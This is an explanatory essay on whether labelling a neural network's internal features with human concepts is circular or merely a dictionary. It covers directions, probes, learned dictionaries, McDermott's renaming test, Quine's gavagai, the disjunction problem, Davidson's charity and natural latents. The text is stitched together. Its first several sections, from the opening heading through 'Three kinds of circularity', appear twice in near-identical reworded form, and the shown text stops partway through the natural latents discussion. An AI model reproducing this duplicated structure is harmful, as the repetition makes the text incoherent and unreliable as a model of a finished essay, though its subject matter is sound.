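# Whether labelling a neural network's internal features with human concepts is circular or merely a dictionary

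## What a label on an internal feature says, and how it could be circular

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Much of the work is labelling. A researcher finds a measurable quantity inside a network, looks at which inputs make it high or low, and labels it with a human word or phrase, such as "curve" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers then use these labels to explain why the network behaves as it does.

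Critics complain that the practice is circular, because the researcher supplies the words and often the test that the words pass, and so gets back only what they put in. Critics also complain that it produces merely a dictionary, a list that pairs parts of the network with words but leaves out how the parts work together. Answering one complaint does not necessarily answer the other, because an accurate list can explain very little, and even an elaborate explanation can be circular.

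### Networks, neurons and directions

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. An image enters as the brightness values of its pixels. A text enters as a sequence of short chunks, and the network swaps each chunk for a list of numbers. The calculation then runs through layers, each of which takes the list from the layer before and produces a new one. In a simple layer, each entry in the new list comes from one neuron, a small computing unit that multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. With incoming numbers x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the neuron outputs

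a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where f is something simple, such as a rule that replaces negative sums with zero. The output a is the neuron's activation on that input. In a language model, the kind of network that continues a text, each neuron has one activation at every position in the text. People also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces.

A training algorithm gradually adjusts a neural network's weights to improve its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that humans therefore specify how models learn but not what they learn. The finished network has no labels explaining what its parts do, so researchers who wanted to label them began with single neurons. Barez and colleagues describe several successes in their history of the field. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detected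 edges and that deeper layers responded to more complicated patterns. Soon afterwards, two groups examined individual neurons in language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length.

Many neurons are hard to label this way because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things an observer regards as unrelated. A neuron might be active on coffee, legal disclaimers and the letter Q. Researchers therefore turned to directions. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, treated as a single quantity. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a direction gives them weights of 0.8, 0 and −0.6. If their activations at the word "espresso" are 5, 2 and 1, the direction's value is 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. If they are 1, 7 and 2 at "bicycle", its value is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. A researcher who finds that the value is high on texts about espresso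 and cafetières, and low nearly everywhere else, may well call this the coffee direction.

A layer with thousands of neurons contains infinitely many directions, so researchers have to choose which ones to study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. A researcher can start from a concept, such as coffee, and look for a matching part of the network. They might collect a few hundred sentences about coffee and a few hundred about other things, then train a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from the network's activations. If the probe is a simple weighted sum, its weights are a candidate coffee direction. Alternatively, the researcher can start from the parts, using an algorithm to propose directions without any mention of coffee, and then work out what each direction does.

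The most popular algorithms for proposing directions produce what the field calls a learned dictionary, which is a set of directions found so that each activation (here, the whole list of numbers) is a sum of a few of them. The name is misleading because the entries are lists of weights and contain no words. A person or another program still has to look at entry 1,204 and label it "coffee". The complaint that labelling gives us merely a dictionary is about a bilingual dictionary, which pairs internal items with the human words supplied for them.

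### The item and its content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle of a road sign is painted metal, and its content is that there is a bend ahead. In the coffee case, the vehicle is the weighted combination of neurons, and the content is whatever the combination stands for in the text. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a neuron or direction and sometimes a property of the input, such as being a curve.

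Because of this ambiguity, "the network has a coffee feature" could mean that a particular direction exists or that the network detects coffee by some means, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A network might detect coffee without having a single direction for it, or it might have a direction that looks like a coffee detector but responds to breakfast. Below, "feature" always means the internal item (a neuron, a direction or an entry in a learned dictionary), never the outside property it responds to. A label is the human word, phrase or sentence that someone attaches to a feature.

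There is no agreed account of what makes the direction stand for coffee rather than for hot drinks, cafés or mornings. Williams and colleagues suggest that its content might depend on the inputs that activate it, the outputs it leads to, the training examples, its relations to other internal features, or some mixture of these. These criteria can support different labels. For example, a direction could be active only on texts about coffee, while increasing its activation by hand makes the model write about any hot drink. Several philosophers hold that no ascription of content is safe without an intervention, which means changing an internal activation and observing what the network then does. Levinstein and Herrmann, writing about attempts to locate a language model's "beliefs", argued that a state which merely carries information is not a belief, because the system must also use that information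 to drive appropriate behaviour.

Harding argued in 2023 that one established intervention, which removes from the activations all the information a simple probe could use to detect a given property, fails to separate the property a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. If coffee and breakfast nearly always occur together in the researcher's sentences, removing one also removes most of the other, so the change in the network's behaviour will not show which of them the network was using.

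### Three readings of a label

Suppose someone labels direction 1,204 of a language model "coffee". A reader can interpret the label in three ways, each of which requires something different to be true of the network.

A label may be an arbitrary name. Meteorologists take hurricane names from a list drawn up in advance, so no observation of a storm could show that its name was wrong. If "coffee" is this kind of name for a feature, "1,204" would work just as well, and the label makes no claim that anyone could dispute.

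A label may be like an entry in a bilingual dictionary. An entry that pairs the Finnish *kahvi* with "coffee" is a claim about how Finnish speakers use the word, and it is false if they use it for tea. Similarly, the label "coffee" is a claim about how the network uses a direction. If the label is right, the direction should be active on a paragraph about flat whites that never contains the word "coffee", and its activation should stay low on text about a coffee table. Sharkey and colleagues note that a description of a component can cover what causes it to activate or what happens after it activates, and preferably covers both. A label that covers both can be wrong about either.

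A label may also be part of a claim that the relations between a network's parts map onto the relations between the parts of a human-readable description. For example, a description might have two rules. If the text mentions a barista, the topic is coffee. If the topic is coffee and the hour is late, the network suggests decaf. Someone who claims that a network works this way has to assign an internal item to each of "barista", "coffee", "late" and "suggest decaf", and then show that these items affect one another as the rules require. Raising the barista item should raise the coffee item. Forcing the coffee item to zero should remove the suggestion of decaf but leave the item for the late hour unchanged. The claim could fail even if each label looked fine by itself, because the items might affect one another differently. Causal abstraction is a formal method for testing such mappings. In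 a family of philosophical theories, structural correspondence of this general kind is what gives internal states their content, and Williams and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to looking only for information about the input.

The complaint about dictionaries is that even if every entry is true, a collection of entries is not a correspondence. Williams and colleagues use an account of mechanism from the philosophy of science, in which explaining a behaviour means identifying parts and activities and showing how their organisation produces it. A dictionary leaves out that organisation, however many correct entries it has. Sharkey and colleagues make a closely related point about learned dictionaries, which break up the activations going into and coming out of a network's mechanisms but do not describe the mechanisms themselves.

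The omission matters more for some uses of the labels than for others. Someone who only wants an alert whenever a model is dealing with coffee needs one reliable label and no theory of the rest. Williams and colleagues favour this kind of pluralism, doubting that a network has a single true breakdown into parts. They would judge a breakdown by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

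### McDermott's renaming test

People in AI have long treated arbitrary names as if they described function. In the 1970s, some programmers gave their routines and data structures flattering names. McDermott, an AI researcher himself, criticized this habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) and called such names "wishful mnemonics".

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the central passage, in which McDermott says that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding. He also thought the name of the General Problem Solver, an early program for solving puzzles, had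 caused a lot of needless excitement. According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

McDermott applied the same test to data. Some programs of the period stored knowledge as a web of named nodes, where a link marked IS-A might connect HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If a programmer renames the second node G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but it now contains the statement that happiness is a G1073. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, extends the test by replacing every name at once. This leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell whether it was once about happiness or hamburgers. The essay concludes that the deleted English names "don't grow back".

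The usual defence is that such words are only shorthand and the experts know better. Mitchell considers this defence when discussing IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands" context and a lead researcher's remark that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, "thought" it would win. She replies that the shorthand can mislead the public and the press, and can also unconsciously shape how the experts themselves think about their systems. Her reply applies to "coffee" as much as to "understands". A researcher may adopt "coffee" as a handy tag for a feature and later explain the model's output by saying that its coffee feature was on.

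If we rename the direction G0412, we still have the weights that define it, the texts on which it is high or low, the changes in the model's output when someone raises or lowers it, and its connections to earlier and later layers. A second researcher who has never seen the old label could study all this and might come back with "coffee". McDermott's examples are different because the HAPPINESS node had no tie to anything happy except its name. Training gave G0412 ties to text, so there is some chance of recovering the label from them, even though it only ever existed in the first researcher's notes.

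Agreement between readers on a feature's name is weaker evidence than it looks. The usual way to find a name is to read the inputs on which the feature is most active and look for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters may project human concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones, and that the method often yields plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from. Two people who read the same twenty snippets about G0412 can therefore agree on "coffee" and both be wrong. The renaming test removes the influence of the word itself but not the influence of the sample.

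### Three kinds of circularity

People who call labelling circular may have any of three faults in mind, and a procedure can have one without the others.

A procedure is circular in vocabulary if it can return only concepts that the interpreter supplied. Suppose a researcher trains probes for coffee, tea and cocoa, and concludes that the network sorts drinks into those three kinds. The label vocabulary, meaning the set of words or descriptions that labels can come from, has only three members here. If the network had a direction for "anything served in a ceramic cup", the researcher would either miss it or mistake it for an imprecise coffee direction. This circularity limits what a researcher can discover, but a label can still be wrong, since the coffee probe may fail to find anything.

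A label is circular in evidence if its author tests it on the evidence that produced it, or has it judged by the same person or model that produced it. For example, a researcher might read the twenty texts on which the direction is most active, label it "coffee", and then cite the same twenty texts as confirmation, even though the label was written to fit them. I think this is the most damaging of the three, because the result provides no information but still looks like a finding.

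The claim that a network's features are interpretable is circular by definition if only interpretable items count as features. For example, a team might examine a thousand directions, set aside four hundred as noise because nobody can name them, and then report that the network's features are interpretable.

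## What a label on an internal feature says, and how it could be circular

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Much of the work is labelling. A researcher finds a measurable quantity inside a network, looks at which inputs make it high or low, and attaches a word or phrase to it, such as "curve" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers then use these labels to explain why the network behaves as it does.

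Critics make two complaints about labelling a network's internal features with human concepts. One is that it is circular, because the researcher supplies the words and often the test that the words pass, so the result only repeats the researcher's assumptions. The other is that it produces merely a dictionary, which pairs parts of the network with words but leaves out how the parts work together. Answering one complaint need not answer the other, since an accurate dictionary can explain very little and an elaborate explanation can still be circular.

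### Networks, neurons and directions

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. An image enters as the brightness values of its pixels. A text enters as a sequence of short chunks, and the network swaps each chunk for a list of numbers. The calculation then runs through layers, each of which takes the list from the layer before and produces a new one. In a simple layer, each entry in the new list comes from one neuron, a small computing unit that multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. With incoming numbers x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the neuron outputs

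a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where f is something simple, such as a rule that replaces negative sums with zero. The output a is the neuron's activation on that input. In a language model, the kind of network that continues a text, each neuron has one activation at every position in the text. People also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces.

A training algorithm sets a neural network's weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs improve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that humans specify how models learn but not what they learn. The finished network has no labels for its parts, and researchers who wanted to add them began with single neurons. Barez and colleagues describe several early successes. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detected edges and that deeper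 layers responded to more complicated patterns. Soon afterwards, two groups examined individual neurons in language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length.

Many neurons are hard to label this way because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things an observer regards as unrelated. A neuron might be active on coffee, legal disclaimers and the letter Q. Researchers therefore turned to directions. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, treated as one quantity. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a direction gives them weights of 0.8, 0 and −0.6. If their activations at the word "espresso" are 5, 2 and 1, the direction has the value 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. If they are 1, 7 and 2 at "bicycle", it has the value 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. A researcher who finds that this value is high on texts about espresso and cafetières,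 and low nearly everywhere else, may well call it the coffee direction.

A layer with thousands of neurons contains infinitely many directions, so researchers have to choose which ones to study. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to choose. A researcher can start from a concept, such as coffee, and look for a part of the network that matches it. They might collect a few hundred sentences about coffee and a few hundred about other things, then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the network's activations. If the probe is a simple weighted sum, its weights are a candidate coffee direction. Alternatively, the researcher can start from the parts, using an algorithm to propose directions without specifying any concept, and then work out what each one does.

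One popular family of algorithms for proposing directions produces a "learned dictionary", a set of directions chosen so that each activation (here, the whole list of numbers) is a sum of a few of them. The name is misleading, because the entries are lists of weights and contain no words. A person or another program still has to examine an entry, say number 1,204, and label it "coffee". The complaint that labelling yields merely a dictionary is about the resulting list of labels, which pairs internal items with human words, as a bilingual dictionary pairs words in two languages.

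### The item and its content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle of a road sign is the painted metal, and its content is that there is a bend ahead. In the coffee case, the vehicle is the weighted combination of neurons, and the content is whatever that combination stands for in the text. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a neuron or direction and sometimes a property of the input, such as being a curve.

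"The network has a coffee feature" could mean that a particular direction exists in the network, or that the network detects coffee by some means, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A network might detect coffee well without having a single direction for it, or it might contain a direction that looks like a coffee detector but actually responds to breakfast. Here, a feature is always the internal item (a neuron, a direction or an entry in a learned dictionary), never the outside property it responds to. The label is the human word, phrase or sentence that somebody attaches to the feature.

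There is no agreed account of what makes the direction stand for coffee rather than hot drinks, cafés or mornings. Williams and colleagues list the candidates: the content might depend on the inputs that activate the vehicle (here, the direction), the outputs it leads to, the training examples, its relations to other vehicles, or some mixture of these. These criteria can support different labels. For example, a direction could be active only on texts about coffee, yet artificially increasing its activation could make the model write about any hot drink. Some philosophers hold that ascribing content requires evidence from interventions like this, in which someone changes an internal activation and observes what the network then does. Levinstein and Herrmann, writing about attempts to locate a language model's "beliefs", argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses the information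 it carries to drive appropriate behaviour.

Interventions also need care. One established method removes from the activations everything a simple probe could use to read a given property. Harding, cited by Williams and colleagues, argued in 2023 that this method fails to separate the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. If coffee and breakfast nearly always occur together in the researcher's sentences, removing one also removes most of the other, and the researcher cannot tell from the change in the network's behaviour which of them the network was using.

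### Three readings of a label

Suppose someone labels direction 1,204 of a language model "coffee". A reader can interpret that label in three ways, each of which requires something different to be true of the network.

A label may be an arbitrary name. Meteorologists name hurricanes from a list they draw up in advance, so no observation of a storm could show that its name was wrong. If the label "coffee" is arbitrary in this way, "1,204" would do just as well, and there is nothing about the label to dispute.

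The label may be like an entry in a bilingual dictionary. An entry that translates the Finnish *kahvi* as "coffee" is a claim about how Finnish speakers use the word, and it is false if they use it for tea. The label is likewise a claim about how the network uses the direction. It predicts that the direction should be active on a paragraph about flat whites that never contains the word "coffee", and that its activation should stay low on text about a coffee table. Sharkey and colleagues note that a description of a component can cover what causes it to activate, what happens after it activates, or preferably both. A label that covers both can be wrong about either.

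A label may also be part of a claim of correspondence, which says that the relations between a network's parts match the relations between the parts of a human-readable description. For example, a description might say that if the text mentions a barista, the topic is coffee, and that if the topic is coffee and the hour is late, the response is to suggest decaf. Someone who claims that a network works this way has to assign an internal item to each of "barista", "coffee", "late" and "suggest decaf", and then show that these items affect one another as the description says. Raising the barista item should raise the coffee item. Setting the coffee item to zero should remove the suggestion of decaf but leave the "late" item unchanged. The claim could fail even if each label looked right by itself, because the items might affect one another in some other way. Causal abstraction is a formal method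 for testing such mappings. A family of philosophical theories goes further and holds that structural correspondence of this general kind is what gives internal states their content. Williams and colleagues suggest these theories as an alternative to looking only at the information that a state carries.

Critics who call the labels merely a dictionary accept that the entries may be true, but object that a collection of entries is not a correspondence. Williams and colleagues draw on an account of mechanism from the philosophy of science, in which explaining a behaviour means identifying parts and activities and showing how their organisation produces it. Ten thousand correct entries would leave out that organisation. Sharkey and colleagues make a related point about learned dictionaries, which break up the activations going into and coming out of a network's mechanisms but do not describe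 the mechanisms themselves.

How serious the omission is depends on what the labels are for. Someone who only wants to detect when a model is dealing with coffee needs one reliable label and no theory of the rest of the network. Williams and colleagues favour this kind of pluralism. They question whether a network has a single true breakdown into parts, and would judge a breakdown by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

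### McDermott's renaming test

People in AI have long inferred what a piece of a program does from the arbitrary name it was given. In the 1970s, programmers chose the names of their own routines and data structures, and some chose flattering ones. McDermott (1976), an AI researcher himself, criticized this habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* and called the flattering names "wishful mnemonics".

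Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's central passage. It says that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, an early program for solving puzzles, had caused a lot of needless excitement. According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he thought it should have been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

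McDermott applied the same test to data. Some programs of the period stored knowledge as a web of named nodes, where a link marked IS-A could connect HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If a programmer renames the second node G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but it now contains the statement that happiness is a G1073. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, extends the test by replacing every name at once, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell from this whether it once concerned happiness or hamburgers, and the essay concludes that if the English names are deleted, "they don't grow back".

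Mitchell argues that such words can mislead the public and the press, and can also shape how experts think about their systems without the experts noticing. She is answering the usual defence, that the words are only shorthand and the experts know better. Her examples are IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands" context and a lead researcher's remark that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, "thought" it would win. Her argument also applies to "coffee". A researcher may adopt the word as a convenient label for a feature and later explain the model's output by saying that its coffee feature was on.

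If we rename the direction G0412, we lose only its label, which was never anywhere but in the researcher's notes. We still have the weights that define the direction, the texts on which it is high or low, the changes in the model's output when someone raises or lowers it, and its connections to earlier and later layers. A second researcher who had never seen the old label could study this evidence and might also label the direction "coffee". This makes the trained network different from McDermott's examples. His HAPPINESS node was tied to happiness only by its name, whereas training gave G0412 ties to text that remain when the name is removed.

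Agreement on a label is weaker evidence than it looks. A common way to name a feature is to look for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters may project human concepts onto a network that is using unfamiliar ones, and that the method often yields plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from. Two people who read the same twenty snippets about G0412 can therefore agree on "coffee" and both be wrong. The renaming test removes the influence of the word itself, but not the influence of the sample.

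### Three kinds of circularity

People who call labelling circular may have any of three faults in mind, and a procedure can have one without the others.

A procedure is circular in vocabulary if it can return only concepts that the interpreter supplied. Suppose a researcher trains probes for coffee, tea and cocoa, and concludes that the network sorts drinks into coffee, tea and cocoa. The label vocabulary, which is the set of words or descriptions that labels can come from, has only those three members. If the network had a direction for "anything served in a ceramic cup", the researcher would either miss it or mistake it for an imprecise coffee direction. This limits what the researcher can discover, but a label can still be wrong, since the coffee probe may fail to find anything.

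A label is circular in evidence if its author tests it on the evidence that produced it, or has it judged by the same judge that produced it. For example, a researcher might read the twenty texts on which the direction is most active, write down "coffee", and then cite the same twenty texts as confirmation, though the label was bound to fit them. This is probably the most damaging of the three faults, because the outcome looks like a result but contains no information.

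The claim that features are interpretable is circular if "feature" is defined to include only interpretable items. For example, a team might examine a thousand directions, set aside four hundred as noise because nobody can name them, and announce that the network's features are interpretable.

How easily a label becomes circular depends on what people agree to count as a feature, and the field has no settled definition. *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, a question on a web forum, complains that earlier work implicitly defines features in a human-centred way, as if networks had to divide up images and text as people do. The post also reports that Chris Olah's team at the AI company Anthropic defines a feature as something to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron. This definition doesn't refer to people, but it is hard to apply because nobody has the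 larger network to examine. The post objects that the definition only defers the question, and says the team admits it is flawed.

Another option is to count whatever the algorithm returns as a feature. This leaves open whether features are interpretable, but some of them may be by-products of the algorithm. Williams and colleagues include use in their provisional definition. On their account, a feature involves an aspect of the network's internals that corresponds to an outside condition, and the network exploits that condition to carry out a task. Sharkey and colleagues find it hard to give a satisfying formal definition. They note that many researchers now call the entries of a learned dictionary "latents" to avoid the confusion, and that even a confused concept can be useful in practice.

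### Whether the label could have failed

A label needs a test that it could fail, using evidence that played no part in choosing it. For the coffee direction, the researcher could write down the label, stop editing it, and give it to someone who has not seen the original examples. That person also gets fifty new texts, including a roastery's accounts, a recipe for cocoa and an advertisement for a coffee table, and predicts where the activation will be high. The researcher compares the predictions with the measured values, then increases the activation along the direction and checks whether the model's output mentions coffee. Finally, the researcher repeats the whole procedure on a null model, a comparison system such as an untrained network in which the claimed meaning should be absent. If labels for directions in the untrained network pass just as often, passing is no evidence of what the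 trained network has learned.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend much the same attitude. They treat every description of a component as a hypothesis, ask whether it predicts the network's behaviour well, and regret that the field has so often confused hypotheses with conclusions. They also describe tougher tests. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues checked their account of a curve detector in an image network by replacing the original parts with simple ones they built by hand, which gave a false account many chances to fail.

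New evidence can support a label even when the label is wrong. Sharkey and colleagues mention that some image networks identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. If a feature that responds to fingers were labelled "fish", new photographs of fishermen holding fish would support the label, but a photograph of a fish in open water would contradict it. The new evidence has to include cases where the label and its most likely alternatives predict different things.

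A researcher can use human words for features without being circular. A surveyor who measures a cave in metres chose the unit, but whether the measurement is forty or ninety depends on the cave. Similarly, the researcher's vocabulary limits which labels are available, but whether a label passes testing depends on the network. Every description uses the describer's own terms, so if that were enough for circularity, every description would be circular, including those in geology. If the vocabulary is poor, the best available word may fit badly, but predictions based on it will then fail, and a researcher can count the failures. The harder worry is that two labels with different meanings might both pass every possible test, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued about translation between human languages.

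## Quine's translator and the matching of concepts between systems

W. V. Quine's best-known example of two meanings that pass the same tests comes from *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist trying to learn the language of a people no outsider has met before. She has no interpreter and no related language to start from. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit" as a provisional translation.

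Once the linguist thinks she knows the local signs for yes and no, she tests her translation by saying "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting the replies. Suppose speakers agree whenever a rabbit is in view and disagree otherwise. Their replies fit "rabbit", but they fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because a rabbit is in view exactly when an undetached part of one is. They also fit "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's history. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at one of its stages.

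The linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part" by pointing at an ear, then at a foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part", but the question uses the local expression for "is the same as", which she also had to translate. If that expression really means "belongs to the same animal as", speakers will say yes even though they are talking about parts. She can keep either translation of "gavagai" as long as she adjusts her translations of "same", the plural and the number words to suit.

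Quine concluded that two linguists could write complete translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say but contradict each other. He called this the indeterminacy of translation, and he thought more evidence could not resolve it because there is no fact about which manual is right.

### A feature that is active on rabbits

Suppose direction 2,077 of an image network is active on pictures of rabbits. One researcher labels it "rabbit" and her colleague prefers "undetached rabbit part". They each predict whether it will be active on a set of new pictures, and their predictions all match. A picture of a severed rabbit's foot doesn't distinguish the labels, because the foot is neither a rabbit nor an undetached part of one. Intervening doesn't distinguish them either, because if increasing activation along the direction in a network that generates pictures makes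 rabbits appear, rabbit parts appear too.

They next look at how direction 2,077 affects the rest of the network. Suppose it feeds into a later feature that seems to count animals, and that this later feature has the value 3 on a picture of three rabbits. This seems to conflict with the colleague's labels, since three rabbits have twelve legs and six ears. But he can relabel the later feature "number of animals that these parts belong to", and his labels fit again. If another feature conflicts with his labels, he can relabel that one too.

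The colleague's strategy is much easier with a bilingual dictionary than with a correspondence. In a dictionary he can change one entry and leave the others alone, whereas in a correspondence he has to change many labels together. Quine's argument is that he could still do it. (A related objection, that a sufficiently free mapping can match almost any system to almost any description, comes up below with the arithmetic network.)

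Most disagreements about labels are more ordinary than Quine's. The serious rivals to "rabbit" are labels such as "long ears", "brown fur on grass" or "animal in a hutch", and a few pictures of hares, donkeys and rabbits in snow would tell them apart. No picture can tell Quine's three candidates apart, because they differ in meaning but always predict the same things. For a researcher who hasn't yet tested pictures like these, the ordinary rivals are a more urgent problem than Quine's.

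### Horses, and cows at night

A harder case for everyday labelling is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made prominent in the 1980s. Suppose a feature is active on 980 pictures of horses and 20 pictures of cows at night. We could label it "horse" and say that the network made 20 mistakes, or label it "horse or cow at night" and say that the network made none.

If a feature stands for whatever reliably activates it, the second label is always correct and the network can never make an error. A label that simply listed every input that activates the feature would fit perfectly but be uninformative. The first label is also impossible to refute if the researcher can attribute every unexpected activation to an error by the network. A researcher who waits until after seeing the results to decide whether to widen the label or blame the network can make any result fit, so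 the evidence for the label is circular.

We can choose between the two labels by asking what the feature is for. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers base this kind of purpose on a history of selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function, even in a heart that fails to pump. Similarly, if training strengthened a feature because its activity on horses reduced the network's errors, its function is to detect horses, and its activity on a cow is a malfunction.

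This works less well for networks than for hearts. If the training pictures included no cows at night, nothing in training pushed the network to separate them from horses, and it is hard to find anything in the training history that makes the feature's response to this cow a mistake. Training also rewards the output of the whole network, not the accuracy of each part. A feature that is active on horses, cows at night and grand pianos would work well if later features told them apart.

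Another approach is to look at what the network does next. If it captions the dark picture "a horse in a field" and fills in a mane when asked to brighten the picture, it is treating the cow as a horse, and daylight would show the mistake. If later layers instead combine the feature with information about the darkness and give horse and cow roughly equal probability, "horse or cow at night" is an accurate label. A researcher can set the feature to zero on the picture of the cow at night and check whether the caption changes, and the result could support either label.

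Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers have neglected careful studies of edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can help show what mechanism is at work. The cow at night is one such edge case. It also affects judgements of polysemanticity, because a feature that is active on two apparently unrelated things may have two roles, or one role in which the network sometimes makes mistakes.

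### Davidson's principle of charity

Donald Davidson, who was strongly influenced by Quine, thought that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of her sentences together. *Radical Interpretation* (1973) starts from the sentences that the speaker holds to be true. Whether she holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what she believes. We could work out the meanings if we knew her beliefs, or her beliefs if we knew the meanings, but at the start we know neither.

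Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, about the things around her. Holding belief roughly steady lets the interpreter solve for meaning. The principle still allows for mistakes. In a 1974 lecture, Davidson described a companion who looks at a passing ketch and admires the "handsome yawl". Both are two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" a little differently.

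The same reasoning applies to the horse feature. A cow in the dark is hard to see and has roughly the outline of a horse, so a charitable interpreter can explain the feature's activation as a mistake and keep the label "horse". If the feature were also active on cows in bright sunlight from ten feet away, a mistake would be harder to believe and the label would have to change. Charity therefore helps an interpreter judge whether the network has made a mistake or the label is wrong, though it doesn't supply a precise rule.

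Under the principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that the network mostly agrees with us. Her reasoning is circular if she then cites that agreement as evidence that the network shares our concepts, since she assumed much of it from the start. But the assumption covers most of the labels taken together and doesn't settle any particular one. She can assume that a network is mostly right about animals and still find that direction 2,077 is active on hares. Charity is then a precondition for testing individual labels, much as someone checking a thermometer has to assume that most of her other instruments work.

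The general assumption can also fail. Suppose a researcher searches for the assignment of labels that makes a network correct most often. If even the best assignment does badly, charity doesn't work for that network. If it does well, she still needs the comparison with an untrained network, because a search with so few constraints might succeed on any network.

Davidson argued that if we cannot interpret a creature as mostly right, we have no reason to count it as having beliefs or speaking a language. Applied to networks, this argument would make labelling nearly circular by definition, because a network would count as having features only if we could interpret them. But a program could win every game of Go using internal features that no person could label, and it would be strange to conclude that it had no features. We can measure a network's success at its task without interpreting any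 of its parts, which gives us some independent reason to think that it tracks something relevant, though not that it tracks the things we have words for.

### A variable that another agent must also have

A more ambitious response to Quine is that different minds arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) tried to prove that this must happen under certain conditions. They use "latent variable" to mean a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. (The "latents" of a learned dictionary are something different.) They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about the world but may use different latent variables to do it. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work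 out the value of hers.

Take two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. One condition is mediation, which requires the observations to be independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which requires that we can recover Λ from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can estimate the temperature very accurately from either of two chunks of gas that are some distance apart, so it satisfies redundancy. Once we know the temperature, the detailed positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in the other, so it also satisfies mediation.

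The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to split the data into those two parts, and each use a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's latent accounts for the whole connection between the two observations, so it must contain any information they share. If Alice can determine her latent from either observation alone, its value is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must therefore contain it.

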